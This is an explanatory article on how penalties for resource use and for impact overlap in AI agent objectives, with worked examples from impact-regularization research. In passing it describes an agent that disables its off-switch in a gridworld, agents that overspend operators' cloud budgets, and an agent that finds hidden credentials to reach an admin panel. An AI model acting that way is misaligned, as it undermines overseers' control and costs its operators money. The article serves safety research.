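# Double counting when an AI agent's objective penalizes both resource use and impact

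## The two penalties and why a designer might use both

An AI agent is a program that chooses its own actions to score well on an objective its designer writes. If the objective covers only the task, the agent has no reason to be careful with anything else. One remedy is to subtract penalties from the score. A designer can penalize the agent for the resources it takes or uses, such as money, computing power, energy or time, and for its impact, meaning how far an action changes what the agent could achieve afterwards. The two penalties overlap because what an agent can achieve depends largely on its resources, so an objective that contains both may penalize the agent twice for the same consequence.

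A case from May 2026 shows the kind of action at issue. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes an agent whose operator wanted an index of DN42, a hobbyist network where people practice running internet infrastructure. The operator had given it a key to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computers, and a deadline of the following week, when the key would expire. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the agent decided the job needed five servers with 48 virtual processors each, plus load balancers. It then repeatedly reapplied its setup template, duplicating the whole arrangement. AWS billed the operator $6,531.30 and later reduced the bill to $1,894. Community members estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have handled the work.

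Suppose another agent faces the same choice under a more careful objective. It has a small job to finish, and it could rent five large servers to finish sooner. Its objective penalizes both the rent and the options the servers bring, because an agent with five powerful machines can do many things it could not do before. Whether the second penalty is a fair addition or repeats the first depends on what the designer meant the first one to cover.

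### Reward, value and attainable utility

Most work on impact penalties uses the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. At each time step the world is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and a reward function R(s, a) returns a number. The state then changes, perhaps partly by chance. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and the agent looks for the policy that collects the most reward over time. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, a little below 1, so later rewards count for less. The do-nothing action, or no-op, written ∅, has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

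The value of a state, for a given goal, is the total discounted reward that the best policy for that goal would collect from there. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) calls this optimal value "attainable utility". It is defined even for goals the agent never pursues. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a first and then pursuing the goal as well as possible, so the gap between Q(s, a) and Q(s, ∅) is how much the action raises or lowers the agent's prospects for that goal. In the server example, the agent's only goal is to finish its small job, but one can still ask how well it could render a film or host a busy website, and whether renting the servers changes the answer.

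### Two ways to measure impact

Impact penalties are older than attainable utility. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) gave an AI the objective u − μR, in which u is its ordinary goal, R is a penalty for having a large impact, and μ sets how much the penalty matters. They proposed to measure impact by comparing the world in which the AI runs with the world in which nobody ever managed to switch it on. The comparison would cover millions or billions of facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. It must leave out the AI's own electricity consumption, which is too directly connected with whether the AI is on, but it can include the entire county's consumption if the AI's share is too small to stand out from normal variation. Their impact term therefore already excluded one measure of resource use, though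 not to avoid double counting.

Later proposals have the same shape and different letters. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract β·d from the reward, where d is the deviation from a baseline, the situation with which they compare the agent's effect. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, subtract λ times a scaled penalty. If R is always the task reward, D the impact penalty and λ its weight, all three objectives become R − λD. The letter μ is then free for the weight on resources. (It is an easy trap, since Armstrong and Levinstein's μ is λ, and their R is D.)

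A designer might weight a penalty on irreversible acts rather than ban them because some tasks require them. Krakovna and colleagues compare an agent that would break a vase on the shortest path to its destination with an agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette. Neither act is reversible, so a ban would prevent the omelette as well as the broken vase. A penalty with a suitable weight outweighs the benefit of the little time the first agent would save, but not the reward for the omelette.

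Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method of Turner and colleagues, starts from a list of auxiliary goals. These are reward functions that the designer supplies alongside the task. The penalty on an action is

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here Qᵢ is the value function for auxiliary goal number i, the sign Σᵢ adds up over all the auxiliary goals, and the vertical bars keep the size of each difference and drop its sign. The raw sum depends on the arbitrary units in which someone wrote the auxiliary rewards, so the method divides it by a scale:

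Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅), and D(s, a) = Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

When the auxiliary rewards are all positive, this scale is the agent's total ability to pursue the auxiliary goals after doing nothing. An action that wiped out every one of those prospects would have a D of exactly 1. (The designer can instead scale by the penalty of some mild action.)

To illustrate with invented figures for the server rental, suppose there are three auxiliary goals and the offer expires unless the agent takes it now.

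| Auxiliary goal | Value after doing nothing | Value after renting | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Render a film | 10 | 14 | +4 |
| Host a website | 20 | 21 | +1 |
| Buy a data set | 10 | 9 | −1 |

The servers help with the film and the website, but the rent leaves less money for the data set. The sizes of these changes add up to 6, and dividing by the scale of 40 gives D = 0.15. This is an absolute penalty because it counts every change. A decrease-only penalty would count only the lost value, giving 1/40, or 0.025, and an increase-only penalty would count only the gains, giving 5/40, or 0.125.

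Turner and colleagues argue for penalizing gains in capability as well as losses. They consider an agent whose overseers are about to shut it down. Compared with being off, avoiding the shutdown raises the agent's prospects for nearly every goal, so a decrease-only penalty does not discourage it. In their test of this case, set in a small grid of squares, the absolute version of AUP, which also penalizes increases, left the off-switch alone, while an otherwise identical decrease-only version disabled it. As early as 2018, the forum post *Towards a New Impact Measure* listed acquiring resources among the basic AI drives that its proposed measure should neutralize. The method is thus meant to penalize the servers' extra capacity.

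Relative reachability, the measure of Krakovna and colleagues, looks at states of the world where AUP looks at goals, and it counts losses only:

D(s; s′) = (1/N) Σₓ max(Reach(s′, x) − Reach(s, x), 0)

In this formula, s is the agent's current state, s′ is the baseline state, and x runs over all N possible states. Reach(s, x) measures how easily the agent could get from s to x, on a scale from 0 to 1. It equals a discount factor γᵣ raised to the power of the number of steps in the best route, or the expected value of that power if chance plays a part. With γᵣ at 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.729, and one five steps away has 0.590. An action that lengthened the route from three steps to five would add 0.139 to the sum for that state. An action that shortened the route would add nothing, because the max replaces negative differences with zero.

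Relative reachability averages over all states so that the penalty grows with the size of the damage. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, reaches its maximum at the first irreversible act, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one. Under certain conditions, relative reachability is a special case of AUP in which the agent has one auxiliary goal per state, with a reward of 1 for being in that state, and only decreases in its ability to achieve these goals are penalized. A designer can decide whether to penalize gains independently of whether to track goals or states.

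The choice of baseline can also cause problems. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop changes that other people are making. Krakovna and colleagues test for this in a small simulated sushi restaurant, where an agent can take a dish off the conveyor belt before a hungry customer gets it. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from the end of a belt is penalized at every later step because the vase is intact, so it puts the vase back and lets it break. The stepwise inaction baseline, which both groups prefer, compares each action only with doing nothing at that step, so each transition is penalized once. Repeated penalties are therefore a known fault in this literature, but this baseline only prevents repetition over time within a single penalty. It does not address a second term elsewhere in the objective.

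Comparing one step at a time also makes delayed effects look small. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that has two steps in which to disable its off-switch, and a single auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. At their default γ of 0.996, the auxiliary value is 250 if the agent disables the switch now and 249 if it does nothing now and disables it at the next step. The penalty is therefore 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 250. To fix this, they let both branches, acting and doing nothing, run for several steps without further action and compare the values at the end. The same problem arises when an agent rents servers. If it could just as well rent them a minute later, doing nothing now barely lowers the auxiliary values, so the single-step penalty on renting is tiny. The invented figures above therefore needed an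 offer that lapses.

### What a resource cost can charge

The designer of a resource cost C has to decide which event triggers the penalty, though C looks simpler. It can apply when the agent acquires a resource by buying it, renting it, or receiving permission to use it. It can apply for each hour or day that the agent holds the resource and keeps it from other uses. It can also apply when the agent consumes the resource, such as when fuel burns or money leaves the account. A single rented server can trigger all three, with a setup fee, an hourly rate, and a price for each gigabyte it sends.

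The DN42 agent acquired machines and held them, whereas the coding agent described in *AI makes mistakes, too* (Albergotti, 2026) used up tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill. Running on Albergotti's own computer, it got into a loop and reviewed the same data over and over. OpenAI charged him in $5 installments, more than 20 times on some days, for a total just short of $500. The agent gained nothing that would have helped with any other goal. A penalty on consumption would count this waste, which a penalty on acquiring equipment would miss.

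### Why want each term

C is attractive because someone usually counts the resources already. On AWS, a log records a server's launch within minutes. The designer can multiply the number of machines by a list price and have a usable C almost at once, without modeling the agent's future or assuming anything about what else anyone might want to do. Billing data is a worse source because, as InfoQ notes, it can lag by up to 24 hours, so budget controls that rely on it act after the agent has spent the money. Measuring resource use also helps only if someone uses the measurements to make decisions. Jacobs, in *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project*, relays a Financial Times account of an Amazon project that ran 860% over its budget for five months before anyone noticed.

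C leaves out everything that isn't metered. *Impact Regularization*, a reference page on the subject, gives the example of an AI that earns a reward for crossing a room. The best policy makes a huge mess as it sprints to the other side. It uses little time and no money, so a penalty on resource use does not discourage it, and a penalty on time even encourages the sprint. *HarvestBench* (2026) builds this conflict into a test for agents based on large language models. The agent plays a game with a fuel supply, its task instructions never mention harm to animals, and avoiding that harm uses fuel. A penalty on fuel in such a game favors the harmful plan, so penalizing resource use can encourage side effects as well as miss them.

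An impact penalty is meant to cover these cases without listing them. Turner and colleagues reason that designers will often write the wrong reward function and correct it later, and that the correction is useless if the agent has already broken something irreplaceable. A factory robot that wrecks an expensive machine makes every goal that needs the machine harder to achieve, including the one its designers should have written down. If the agent preserves its ability to pursue many goals, it probably preserves its ability to pursue the right one, even though nobody has specified it. Their experiments give this some support. An ordinary learning agent pushed a crate irretrievably into a corner and bumped into a person. AUP agents avoided both side effects with randomly generated auxiliary goals, and five such goals were enough. But these were toy gridworlds, and random goals may work much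 less well where the state of the world is harder to write down.

Researchers have since applied cruder side-effect penalties to language-model agents. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents do favors for one another, some of which can harm an absent team. An explicit penalty on harmful favors cut the rate of harm among the risky "trap" favors from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also cut the share of favors that agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, so part of the safety came from doing less. The experimenters had chosen which harm to penalize beforehand. AUP is meant to work without such advance knowledge, but Overman and Bayati (2026) point out in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* that the designer has to compute a value function for every auxiliary goal and has no principled way to choose λ.

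### The joint objective and double counting

A designer who wants both kinds of protection can simply subtract both:

R(s, a) − μC(s, a) − λD(s, a)

The weight μ sets how much task reward the agent loses per unit of resource used, and λ does the same for impact. Designers tend to choose the two weights for different reasons. They base μ on resource prices, while Turner and colleagues suggest reading λ, loosely, as the designer's belief about how badly the task reward might be misspecified. A designer could therefore easily choose a sensible value for each weight without ever checking the sum of the two penalties.

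In the five-server example, if μ is 0.02 per server, the resource term subtracts 0.10 from the agent's reward for renting them. D was 0.15, so if λ is 0.67, the default in the AUP experiments, the impact term subtracts another 0.10. The total penalty is 0.20.

Whether that penalty is too high depends on what the designer intended. Suppose one designer considered both the money and the extra capacity and chose 0.10 as the penalty for the whole rental. Her agent's penalty is double what she intended. Another designer meant 0.10 to cover only the money and wanted a further 0.10 for the extra capacity, because she does not trust an agent with five spare servers. Her agent receives exactly the penalty she intended, even though the formula and numbers are the same.

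Double counting means penalizing a consequence more than the designer intended because two terms of the objective both count it. It requires both the excess and the overlap. If μ is too high because someone misread a price list, the penalty is too large, but a second term didn't cause the excess. If C and D both rise when the agent rents a server, the terms overlap, but this is harmless if the designer has split the intended penalty between them. The formula doesn't include the intended total, so checking for double counting requires asking the designer what total penalty they intended for renting a server, and they may never have decided.

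## Which resource transactions are charged twice

Which transactions raise both terms depends on when C applies, whether D counts gains or losses, and which baseline is used. The formula is enough to work this out, but only the designer can say what total penalty they intended.

An invented example covers all of these. An agent holds prepaid credits for computing time, and more credits make every auxiliary goal its designer has supplied easier to achieve. With m credits, for m from 0 to 10, the agent's attainable utility averages m/10 across these goals. The agent starts with 4 credits, so its average is 0.4. The weight μ is 0.05 per credit, and λ is 1. D is the average size of the change in attainable utility, without the scaling step that Turner and colleagues add. The agent can order more credits on its operator's account without giving up anything of its own, but the offer lapses unless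 the agent accepts it at once.

If the agent buys 2 credits, the resource term subtracts 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 from its reward. The purchase also raises its average attainable utility from 0.4 to 0.6, so the impact term subtracts another 0.2. The total penalty is 0.3, or 0.15 per credit, which is three times the value the designer set for μ.

### Why resources change attainable utility

The purchase affects the impact term only because credits help with the auxiliary goals, which the example assumes. Both proofs and empirical evidence bear on how generally this assumption holds.

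The provable part is elementary. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, consider an agent that can choose from a set of policies Π₁, and then from a larger set Π₂ that contains all the old policies and perhaps some new ones. If the environment and the goal stay the same, and the old policies keep their values and cost nothing extra, then

sup V(π) over Π₂ ≥ sup V(π) over Π₁

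Here V(π) is the expected value of following policy π, and sup (the supremum) is the highest value that the policies in a set reach or approach. The inequality holds because an agent that gains resources can still follow every policy it could follow before. For example, an agent with 6 credits can leave 2 untouched and do exactly what it would have done with 4. This is true for any goal, so a free addition of resources never lowers attainable utility.

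The result has limits. The two sides of the inequality can be equal, so extra credits may add nothing. It also covers only resources that are added with nothing else changing, and as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, acquiring something takes time, changes the environment and can provoke a response. An agent that spends an hour arranging a purchase has an hour less before its deadline. An operator who notices an unexplained order might freeze the account, and the agent could then end up able to do less despite having more credits. The inequality is also about the best available policy. AUP uses the same idealized quantity, but the agents in its experiments had to learn their auxiliary value functions from experience, and an agent that had never learned what credits are for would compute no impact from buying them.

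If resources push attainable utility up for many goals at once, they increase what this literature calls power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) sets out a formal definition that Turner developed with other co-authors:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average, over many reward functions R, of [V_R(s) − R(s)]

V_R(s) is the attainable utility of state s for the goal R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, since power should reflect only what the agent can bring about later. The factor in front keeps the result finite when γ is very close to 1. Apart from these two adjustments, power is average attainable utility, which is m/10 in the example. An impact penalty with a broad set of auxiliary goals is therefore close to a penalty on changes in power.

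Whether ordinary resources increase power in this sense is less certain. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) counts gains in money, energy and compute as increases in power to the extent that they make an agent more effective at any end it might set itself, but adds that "any end" is a considerable idealization. Computing credits, for example, do little for an agent whose goal requires a physical repair.

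Turner connected impact to resources in AUP from the start. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, he distinguished two ways an action can differ from doing nothing. The agent may commit substantial resources to its own goal, which makes them unavailable for other goals, or it may improve its ability to achieve a wide range of goals. He counted both as impact, so in the example both spending credits and buying them qualify. He also proved that an agent cannot change its ability to achieve its own goal without changing its ability to achieve at least one other. But the proof covers every goal that a computer program could score, and a designer's short list of auxiliary goals may not include the one that changes.

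The same post also bases its unit of impact on resource use. Turner imagined a device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip, and he divided every other penalty by the penalty for switching the device on. An action with a penalty a thousand times as large would have an impact of 1,000. The designer is therefore already measuring side effects in multiples of a small resource use before adding a separate term for resources.

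The experiments offer indirect support. Turner and colleagues reason that if the values for different goals were unrelated, a designer would have to draw an enormous number of random auxiliary goals before one happened to protect the crate or the pedestrian. Five were enough in their gridworlds, which suggests that the values are correlated. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) later needed only one random goal to avoid many side effects in much larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells turn on and off by fixed rules. But none of these agents had a budget. Their random goals probably all benefited from the agent being free to move around and keep running. The results make it plausible that a broadly useful resource would raise many values at once, but they don't show how much each credit would add.

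Work on language-model agents comes closer to the transactions at issue, but it uses a different measure, called empowerment. Empowerment is the amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions carry about its later states. It is zero for an agent whose choices don't affect what happens next. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) presents an estimator that works from the text of an agent's interactions, and tests it first on simple games. An agent shut in by immovable boxes scored very low, one with an open route scored higher, and one that could push the boxes aside scored higher still. Moves that led to a new state scored higher than moves that broke the rules and changed nothing.

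They then altered a simulated shop website so that the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could use the administrator's panel. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, managed this in 137 of 182 runs when it could remember its previous step. Typing valid credentials scored 0.268 bits on average, against −0.094 for invalid ones. The negative figure comes from the approximation. Passwords showed the clearest effect, scoring 0.154 bits when valid and −0.112 when invalid. The difference for usernames was not statistically significant, which makes sense because a username alone doesn't give access.

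Logging in is an acquisition because the agent gains permission to use something it could not use before. It uses no metered resource, so the two terms would overlap here only if the designer had made the resource term penalize gaining permissions. The study supports the idea that gaining access increases an agent's influence, but it is weak evidence about purchases, because the agents bought nothing and the estimates also rose for irrelevant reasons. One model scored well on a copy of Reddit partly because 40% of its runs went to real websites. In a customer-service test, small models scored well by inventing invalid commands, which returned a variety of error messages.

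An agent's empowerment can also stay the same while it becomes more able to achieve some goals and less able to achieve others. Krakovna and colleagues observe that if an agent replaced the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase, its empowerment might not change, because it would lose access to one state and gain access to another. AUP would count both changes if the auxiliary goals included sushi and vases. An agent that traded one kind of resource for another could therefore have a large impact penalty and unchanged empowerment.

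### Buying, spending and the round trip

Suppose the agent now has 6 credits and spends 2 of them on its task. Its average attainable utility falls from 0.6 back to 0.4. Under an absolute penalty, the impact term again subtracts 0.2. If the resource term penalizes consumption as well as acquisition, it subtracts another 0.1. The total penalty for spending the credits is then 0.3, the same as for buying them.

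The round trip reduces the agent's reward by 0.6, although the agent ends with the 4 credits it had at the start. The resource term accounts for 0.2 of this and the impact term for 0.4. The total penalty is 0.30 for each credit the agent handled, six times the listed penalty of 0.05.

Turner and colleagues' scaling divides by the attainable utility after doing nothing, so D is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 for buying the 2 credits and 0.2/0.6 = 0.33 for spending them. For the same purchase, D would be larger for an agent with fewer credits, reaching 0.2/0.1 = 2 if it started with a single credit. The unscaled version keeps the arithmetic simple and doesn't affect which transactions overlap.

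Designers who price each resource only once still have to choose where to price it. The table shows the six combinations of a single resource price with an absolute, decrease-only or increase-only impact penalty. Each sum lists the resource charge first and then the impact charge, for 2 credits.

| Impact penalty | Price on acquisition | Price on consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Buying: 0.1 + 0.2; spending: 0 + 0.2 | Buying: 0 + 0.2; spending: 0.1 + 0.2 |
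| Decrease-only | Buying: 0.1 + 0; spending: 0 + 0.2 | Buying: 0 + 0; spending: 0.1 + 0.2 |
| Increase-only | Buying: 0.1 + 0.2; spending: 0 + 0 | Buying: 0 + 0.2; spending: 0.1 + 0 |

A transaction is charged twice when the resource term and the impact term are both nonzero for it. An impact term that penalizes absolute change always overlaps with the resource term, whether the resource term penalizes acquisition or consumption. Two of the six combinations have no overlap. If the resource term penalizes acquisition and the impact term penalizes only decreases, the agent incurs the resource penalty when it acquires resources and the impact penalty when it consumes them. If the resource term penalizes consumption and the impact term penalizes only increases, the agent incurs the impact penalty on acquisition and the resource penalty on consumption.

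The total penalty for buying credits and then using them all is 0.5 under both absolute versions and 0.3 under the other four, including the two without overlap. In those four versions, each term applies once, so avoiding overlap only separates the two charges in time. The totals differ when the agent only buys credits or only uses them. If the resource term penalizes acquisition, an agent that buys 2 credits and keeps them incurs a total penalty of 0.1 with a decrease-only impact penalty and 0.3 with an increase-only one. An agent that only uses 2 of the credits it started with incurs 0.2 under the first and nothing under the second. Choosing the sign of the impact penalty to avoid overlap therefore also causes either hoarding or using credits to be penalized less than the other.

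Relative reachability belongs in the decrease-only row. It overlaps with a penalty on spending resources, because spending can make states unreachable, but not with a penalty on acquiring them. In his 2018 post, Turner criticized relative reachability because it doesn't seem to restrain agents from gathering resources useful for almost any goal. A designer who already penalizes acquisition might prefer a measure with this gap, because it avoids penalizing the same acquisition twice.

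Even the overlap with spending depends on two details of the setup. The first is whether the agent can get its credits back. With the discount factor γᵣ set to 1, the measure of Krakovna and colleagues depends only on whether the agent can reach a state, however long it takes. In their experiment, this setting gave no penalty for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, because the agent could put it back. An agent that can always earn its credits back would likewise receive no impact penalty for spending them. With γᵣ below 1, it would receive some penalty for the delay.

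Whether a transaction is charged twice also depends on where the credits appear in the model. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that their measure accounts for the time it takes to reach a state but not for the reward lost along the way. A state one step away counts as close even if taking that step brings a huge negative reward. If the designer represents credits only as a deduction from the agent's reward, the agent has no balance to run down. Its spending then makes no state harder to reach, so the two terms cannot overlap. They can overlap if the balance is part of the state. Two engineers could model the same account in these two ways without realizing that they had chosen different penalties.

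### Charges that repeat over time

The round trip incurs a penalty because absolute changes add up. With a signed measure, the +0.2 for the purchase and the −0.2 for the spending would cancel. The absolute measure counts 0.2 each time, for a total of 0.4.

This is deliberate. Turner's 2018 post includes a proof that no later action can reduce the penalty an agent has already accumulated, because adding absolute values never makes a sum smaller. Otherwise, an agent could cancel the penalty for one big change by making an equally big change in the opposite direction, as with the rescued vase. As a result, the penalty doesn't track the agent's balance, and an agent that starts and ends with 4 credits is still charged for the changes in between.

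The size of the charge also depends on how finely the designer divides time. Suppose the agent can order 2 credits and use them within a single time step. At the end of the step it has 4 credits, as if it had done nothing, and D is zero. If ordering and using are separate steps, D comes to 0.4. *Towards a New Impact Measure* uses the triangle inequality to show that the sizes of several changes in a row add up to at least the size of the overall change, so splitting an action into smaller ones can raise the penalty but never lower it. Turner left open whether an impact measure should depend on the division of time. The resource term doesn't, because the agent uses 2 credits either way. An engineer who shortens the time step for an unrelated reason may therefore create an overlap.

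A poor choice of baseline can penalize the agent repeatedly for the same action. Suppose the agent buys its 2 credits and holds them for 5 steps, including the step in which it buys them. Under the stepwise baseline, the impact term subtracts 0.2 once, for the purchase, because the agent does nothing afterward. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the impact term compares 6 credits with 4 at every step and subtracts 0.2 each time, for a total of 1.0.

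A starting-state baseline would also give 1.0 in this case. With that baseline, if the operator deposited 2 credits as a gift, the agent would also incur a penalty of 0.2 at every step until it got rid of them. The never-acted baseline avoids this because the operator would have made the deposit anyway.

A holding cost is meant to recur at every step. Suppose the designer charges rent of 0.01 per credit per step, so that holding 2 credits costs 0.02 per step. The next table combines this rent with each baseline and leaves out the purchase price, which would add 0.1 to every total.

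| Baseline for D | Impact penalty, 5 steps | Rent, 5 steps | Total, 5 steps | Total, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing at that step | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Never having acted | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Under the stepwise baseline, the rent and the impact penalty overlap only in the first step. After that only the rent applies, so the impact penalty's share of the total shrinks the longer the agent holds the credits. Under the never-acted baseline, both apply at every step, so the overlap grows for as long as the agent holds the credits.

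One argument for repeated charging is that extra capacity, if it makes an agent more dangerous, does so for as long as the agent has it, so ten steps of exposure are worse than one. A designer who accepts this argument still has to decide which term should apply the repeated charge. A holding cost already rises with time, and its rate is easy to see and change. A baseline that charges at every step has the same effect, but its rate depends on λ, which the designer probably chose for other reasons.

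Repeated charging also gives the agent a reason to destroy what it has bought. Under the never-acted baseline, burning the 2 credits after one step would save 0.8 in impact penalties and 0.08 in rent over the remaining four steps. The agent would still gain by burning them if the consumption price were 0.1. Under the stepwise baseline, burning them would save only the rent, and an absolute penalty would subtract a further 0.2, so the agent would do better to keep them.

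### Transactions that only one term counts

Some transactions have a resource cost but no impact penalty, positive or negative. The clearest example is a transaction for a resource that no auxiliary goal can use. Turner and colleagues describe a factory robot that has learned to handle vases, clean and make widgets. These three jobs are its auxiliary goals, and the impact penalty on an action is proportional to the action's relevance to them. If the robot orders 2 credits for a translation service, its prospects for all three jobs stay the same, so the resource term subtracts 0.1 and the impact term subtracts nothing.

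This exception depends on how the designer writes the goals. The random goals in the gridworld experiments assign an arbitrary reward to every state. If the credit balance were part of the state, such goals could rank a balance of 6 above or below a balance of 4, so even useless credits would produce some impact penalty. A designer with a short list of practical goals will therefore see less overlap on specialized resources than one who uses random goals.

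An agent can also have so much of a resource that more makes no difference. Suppose that credits beyond the tenth add nothing to any auxiliary goal, so the two sides of the inequality for larger sets of options are equal. If an agent with 10 credits buys 2 more, its penalty is only the resource charge of 0.1. If an agent with 9 credits places the same order and receives the same invoice, its average rises from 0.9 to 1.0, so its penalty is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. For the original agent, with 4 credits, the same transaction carries a penalty of 0.3. Past the saturation point, only the resource term discourages the agent from accumulating credits.

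Automatic purchases can also separate the two penalties, so that each applies to a different choice. Krakovna and colleagues warn that the stepwise baseline is only as good as its definition of doing nothing. If an agent is driving a car along a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, and since the crash would spill the coffee anyway, the agent gets no penalty for spilling it. Subscriptions raise the same problem. Suppose the account adds 2 credits at the next step unless the agent cancels the order. Letting the order go through counts as doing nothing, so it has no impact penalty, but if the designer penalizes every credit that arrives, it has a resource penalty of 0.1. Canceling leaves the agent with 4 credits instead of 6, so an absolute impact penalty subtracts 0.2. Neither choice incurs both penalties, but the agent does better by letting the subscription renew.

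Gains and losses can also cancel within a single goal. Suppose the agent, rather than the operator, pays for the credits with its own cash, and the cash is as useful as the credits for every auxiliary goal. Gaining the credits raises the attainable utility of each goal by 0.2, and spending the cash lowers it by 0.2. The net change for each goal is zero, so the exchange adds no impact penalty. The objective still deducts the resource charge of 0.1, although the exchange leaves the agent no more or less capable than before.

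The cancellation happens within each goal but not between goals, because AUP takes the absolute value of each goal's change before adding the changes up. In the five-server example, AUP counted gains of 5 and a loss of 1 as a change of 6, for a D of 0.15. Averaging the changes before taking the absolute value would count only the net gain of 4, for a D of 0.10. With that formula, a purchase that helped half of the goals and hurt the other half equally would appear to have no impact.

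How much the two penalties overlap on a purchase thus depends on who pays. An agent that buys from its own budget mostly swaps one resource for another, so its attainable utilities may barely change. But if it can order on someone else's account, it gains the new resource without giving anything up, and both penalties rise. The agent that set out to scan DN42 was ordering on someone else's account, since AWS billed its operator.

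## What the overlap does to the agent's choices

When one purchase raises both penalties, the agent responds to their sum. It rejects some plans that it would otherwise carry out and changes how it carries out others. Those changes can lead it to do more damage than it would with a single penalty.

### The effective price of a resource

Let R, C and D now be totals for a whole plan: the task reward it earns, the resources it uses and its impact. Suppose each unit of resource adds the same amount, k, to the impact penalty, and call the rest of the plan's impact E. Then D = kC + E, and the joint objective becomes

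R − μC − λ(kC + E) = R − (μ + λk)C − λE

The overlap coefficient k converts resources into impact. The residual impact E covers everything else the plan disturbs, such as a broken vase. The agent loses μ + λk, the effective resource price, for each unit of resource it uses. In the computing-credits example, k was 0.1, so a credit with a listed price of 0.05 had an effective price of 0.15.

With μ set to zero, the agent is still penalized for using resources, because λk remains. An agent with μ at 0.15 and an impact penalty that ignored credits would make exactly the same choices as the agent in the example, so nobody could discover the overlap just by watching the agent. They would have to look at the two terms separately.

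The equation D = kC + E is always true because E is defined as whatever kC leaves over. It is useful only if one value of k fits all the plans the agent compares, and often no single value does. For example, k drops to zero once an agent has all the credits it can use, and under the scaling that Turner and colleagues use, k is larger for an agent with fewer credits. In such cases the formula still works for small changes if k is the impact of the next unit.

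Gains and losses that cancel within a goal cause a worse failure. If an action brings in credits that raise a goal's value by 0.2 and also breaks equipment that lowers it by 0.2, D is 0 because the resource gain offsets the damage, and E is −0.2, as if the breakage were a benefit. The designer has to calculate D directly for plans like this.

### Refusing plans that were worth doing

If λ and k are both 1, a plan with a reward of 6 that uses 4 units of resource and has no residual impact scores 6 − 4 = 2 when μ is 0. Doing nothing scores 0, so the agent carries out the plan. When μ is 1, the plan scores 6 − 8 = −2, so the agent does nothing. The agent switches from acting to doing nothing when μ passes 0.5.

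If a plan has no residual impact, the agent accepts it only when its reward per unit of resource exceeds the total penalty per unit. Raising μ from 0 to 1 increases that penalty from 1 to 2, so the agent now rejects plans that yield between 1 and 2 per unit. It still accepts plans with higher rewards. For example, a plan that yielded 10 from the same 4 units would have its net score reduced from 6 to 2, which is still positive. A designer who tests the agent only on high-reward tasks may therefore never see it refuse one.

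*RLNVR* (2025) describes a case from language-model training in which several penalties added up like this. The model lost between 0.1 and 0.3 for each of several faults in its text, such as echoing the prompt, repeating itself or lacking variety. Some of these plausibly overlap, since repetitive text also lacks variety. The rewards for good text typically ran from 0.1 to 0.8, and the combined penalties could cancel them entirely. The model fell back on copying familiar text, although copying was one of the penalized faults. Cutting the penalties by 60–75% restored the balance. The paper is inconsistent about the size of the problem, giving 0.85 both as the total that overwhelmed the rewards and as the total after the cut. The penalties concerned text quality, so the case supports the general point about stacking penalties but provides little evidence about resource use.

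### Swapping resources for side effects

An agent that faces a higher resource price may also look for a cheaper way to do the same job. Keep λ and k at 1 and suppose it has two plans:

| Plan | R | C | E | D | Score at μ = 0 | Score at μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| B | 10 | 1 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

Plan A might rent four machines and work on a private copy of a database. Plan B might use one machine and work on the live database, damaging other people's records. The agent chooses A without the separate resource penalty, but adding that penalty can make it choose B, which raises measured impact from 4 to 4.5. A low penalty weight is enough to cause the switch, which happens once μ exceeds 1/6.

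The extra penalty on resource use makes the agent more willing to cause residual impact in order to save resources. For each unit of resource it saves, the agent will accept up to k + μ/λ of additional residual impact. The first part, k, doesn't raise D, the designer's own measure, because using one unit less also lowers D by k. The second part, μ/λ, is a net increase in D. With both weights at 1, the agent would accept a net increase of up to 3 to save the 3 units that plan B saves, so an increase of 0.5 is well within the limit.

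Whether the switch to B is a mistake depends on why the designer added μ. If μ represents the money spent on resources, and she wants to save money even if impact rises somewhat, then B is the plan she asked for. B is the wrong plan if she meant the impact penalty to cover resource use already and added μ without noticing the overlap.

A designer who saw the damaged records might respond by raising λ, but in this case that would not make the agent choose plan A. With μ at 1, A overtakes B only when λ exceeds 6, and by then both plans score below −18. The agent switches from B, the damaging plan, to doing nothing when λ reaches 2.

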